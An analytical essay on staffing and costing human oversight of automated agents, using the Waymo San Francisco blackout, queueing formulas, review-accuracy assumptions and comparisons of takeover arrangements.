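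Traffic signals began to go dark around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the regulator's definition as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, seems to confuse stops with vehicles when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since only 829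 were there.

According to the SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also backed up. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department said her dispatchers called it 31 times. One wait lasted 53 minutes. The same event had overloaded both groups of staff, so neither could relieve the other.

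Average demand would have given no warning of this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Suppose each of 7,000 crossings had needed a full minute of somebody's time. Spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon, they would have kept fewer than 11 people busy, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. But if 2,400 of those requests had come within one half-hour, they would have needed 80 people, with nobody left for the rest of the fleet. (The minute and the half-hour are invented, since Waymo hasn't published its request volumes.)

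Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's own explanation supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and the checks had worked in smaller outages, but it did not change them as the fleet grew.

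Waymo changed its software instead of hiring for the peak. Ten more seats staffed round the clock would cost $7 million a year at $80 an hour and stand idle nearly every day. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and makes them ask for help less often. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which might have brought the suspension on 20 December forward by most of an hour. Most companies with agents don't have an alert based on staff workload.

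Asking for confirmation less often also leaves fewer chances to catch mistakes. Waymo is relying on its cars to handle dark signals well enough by themselves, and 7,000 crossings in a day is some evidence that they can.

### Queues for reviewers

Even without a power cut, cases don't arrive at regular intervals. One may come in while the person is busy with another, and then it has to wait. If cases arrive at random and the time they take varies a lot, the average wait for a single person is

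wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time per case and ρ is the share of the time that the person is busy. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the average number of cases that a new one finds ahead of it, and each of those takes s on average.

For the seat with 2,000 takeovers of 45 minutes:

| Takeovers a year | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17% | 9 minutes |
| 4,000 | 34% | 23 minutes |
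| 8,000 | 68% | 1.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 86% | 4.5 hours |
| 11,000 | 94% | 12 hours |

Increasing takeovers from 10,000 to 11,000 adds 10% to the work and nearly triples the wait. Having a person idle for a third of the day keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees this may be tempted to add cases.

Some takeovers wait much longer than the average. The chance of waiting longer than a time t is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s), where ρ is the share of time the person is busy and s is the average length of a takeover. With 2,000 takeovers a year, about 5.7% wait more than an hour, even though the person is idle 83% of the time. If a takeover after an hour is too late, 113 cases a year get no help, which causes about five more losses and raises the break-even loss from $7,800 to about $8,300.

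A second seat would rescue nearly all of those 113 cases, but it would cost another $700,800 to avoid five losses, or about $140,000 each. Sharing seats is much better value. If four departments with the same workload pool two seats, the average wait falls to 6 minutes and only 3% of cases wait over an hour. Each department gets faster help than it would from its own seat, at half the cost. This works only if the staff can handle all four kinds of case and the departments don't all have emergencies at the same time, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

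When more cases are waiting than people can handle, somebody has to choose among them. Taking them in order of arrival is simple, and so is taking the largest amount first, but neither is the best use of the person's time. It is better to rank cases by the expected saving per hour:

- A $20,000 case with a 5% chance of failure takes 45 minutes. With h at 0.5%, a takeover saves $900 on average, or $1,200 an hour.
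- A $3,200 case with a 20% chance of failure takes 15 minutes. A takeover saves $624, or about $2,500 an hour.

The smaller case should come first, unless the larger one is about to become irreversible and the smaller one can wait.

The takeover threshold also has to rise as the queue grows. On a quiet day, 45 minutes of work costs $60, so the threshold for the $20,000 case is 0.8%. If a long line of the smaller cases is waiting, the same 45 minutes would otherwise go to three of them and save $1,872. Counting that as the cost of the takeover raises the threshold to 0.5% + 1,872/20,000, or about 9.9%. A system with one fixed threshold will send people too few cases on quiet days and far too many on busy ones, when tired reviewers are already more likely to miss something.

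If a company sends people only the cases that look risky, it learns nothing about the others, and if its risk estimate is wrong for some type of case, it may never find out. It should keep part of the reviewers' time for a random sample of routine cases, as a bank can do with closed money-laundering alerts.

### Trying the agent first

For many tasks, the company can let the agent try, have a person check the result and redo the work by hand if it isn't good enough. Let a be the cost of running the agent, r the cost of the review, w the chance that the result is good and H the cost of doing the work by hand. The expected cost is

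a + r + (1 − w) × H

Trying the agent first costs less on average than doing the work by hand when w > (a + r)/H, where w is the agent's success rate, a is the cost of the agent, r is the cost of a review and H is the cost of doing the work by hand. If a repair costs $20 by hand, a review costs $4 and the agent costs $0.50, trying the agent first saves money when it succeeds more than 22.5% of the time. With a success rate of 95%, the average cost is $5.50.

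The company can also let the agent try up to n times before a person does the work. If the attempts are independent, the expected cost becomes

(a + r) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

With w at 50%, the average cost is $14.50 with one attempt and $11.75 with two. But attempts at the same task usually aren't independent, as METR's repeated runs showed, and a second attempt at a task the agent always fails only adds cost. The company should use the success rate of second attempts, which it can take from its logs.

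These formulas assume that the reviewer always recognises a bad result. That assumption does most of the work. Suppose the reviewer passes half of the bad results, and each one that gets through costs $3,200. With the agent still at 95%, the average cost is

$4.50 + 0.05 × (0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $3,200) = $85

Doing the repair by hand costs $36 on average, including the 0.5% chance that the person makes the $3,200 mistake. The agent would now have to succeed about 98% of the time to be worth trying, up from 22.5%. Leaving missed errors out of the calculation makes delegation look much cheaper than it is, especially when a bad result looks like a good one.

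### Comparing the arrangements

To compare whole arrangements, the company also has to count losses in the 198,000 cases inside the envelope. Suppose the agent causes a loss in 0.1% of them, or 198 a year. Adding the 100 losses from the other 2,000 cases gives 298 a year if nobody steps in. Cases arrive evenly round the clock, and a takeover has to start within an hour unless the company can hold the case safely.

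The table gives the yearly cost of labour plus losses for three sizes of loss. "Held until office hours" means that cases wait in a safe state at night and at weekends, and each delay costs $100. Approval takes three minutes per case, and approvers catch half the bad ones.

| Arrangement | Labour and delay | Losses a year | Total if a loss costs $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
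| Full autonomy | $0 | 298 | $0.15m | $1.49m | $14.9m |
| Office-hours cover, agent continues at night | $166,000 | 278 | $0.31m | $1.56m | $14.1m |
| Held until office hours | $319,000 | 208 | $0.42m | $1.36m | $10.7m |
| A quarter share of two seats, round the clock | $350,000 | 211 | $0.46m | $1.40m | $10.9m |
| One seat of its own, round the clock | $701,000 | 213 | $0.81m | $1.77m | $11.4m |
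| Approval of every case | $800,000 | 149 | $0.87m | $1.55m | $8.3m |

If a loss costs $500, having someone on standby isn't worth the money. At $5,000, holding the cases until morning is cheapest. A dedicated seat is never the best choice here, which is typical for a company with few takeovers, since it can nearly always share a seat or make the cases wait. It needs its own seat only if it can do neither, for example because the work is confidential and can't stop.

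Having a person approve every case has the lowest total cost at $50,000, but only because the approvers catch half the bad cases. At three minutes per case, one person would decide 160 cases in an eight-hour shift. If approvers caught only 5% of the bad cases, about the rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, the total would be slightly higher than under full autonomy, despite the $800,000 spent on approval. They would have to catch about a third of the bad cases for approval to cost less than holding cases until office hours.

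Night cover is worth calculating separately from day cover, because a company that averages the two might keep a night shift that costs far more than it saves. If 80% of takeovers fell within office hours, staffing the other 6,680 hours of the year would cost $534,400 and avoid only 18 losses, or about $30,000 per loss avoided.

The results are sensitive to the price of human work. In the simulated projects of Yan and colleagues, making human work 25% more expensive cut the share of human time from 46% to 14%. A company near a break-even point should recalculate its best arrangement at least once a year, because that arrangement is likely to change when wages or failure rates do.

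### Keeping people in practice

A person who rarely does the work gets worse at it, as Bainbridge argued, and h goes up. In the yearly example, five people share 2,000 takeovers, so each handles about eight a week and should stay in reasonable practice. If a better agent cut the number to 100, the company would still be paying the same five people, but their skills would slowly decline. Each would handle one takeover about every two and a half weeks, and perhaps never the same kind twice in a year.

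Suppose two hours of practice a week keep a person's failure rate in takeovers at 0.5%, instead of letting it rise to 2.5%. For five people over 50 weeks, that takes 500 hours, or $40,000 at $80 an hour. If the five handle 2,000 takeovers a year, the practice prevents 40 losses, so it pays if a loss costs more than $1,000. If they handle only 100, it prevents two, and a loss has to cost more than $20,000. The labour may cost nothing extra, though, because people on standby spend most of their time waiting and can practise for 500 of those hours.

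If people practise by taking 2,000 routine cases a year from the agent, at 15 minutes each, they will cause a loss in 0.5% of them. The agent would have caused a loss in 0.1%, so the practice adds eight losses a year. It also trains people on easy cases, which aren't the ones they will have to take over.

Past takeovers make better training material. May Mobility builds training simulations from real sessions that its remote staff could have handled better. A company that runs AI agents could do the same with the old cases it uses to measure h. At 15 minutes a case, each person would complete 400 in a year. If they made no mistakes, that would be enough to show that their failure rate is below about 0.75%.

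Training new people adds to the cost. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom instruction, closed-course practice and supervised work. If those are calendar days, that is about 340 paid hours, or $27,000 a person at $80 an hour. Training five people to staff a new seat would cost $137,000 before any of them took over a case, and anyone who replaces them would need training too.
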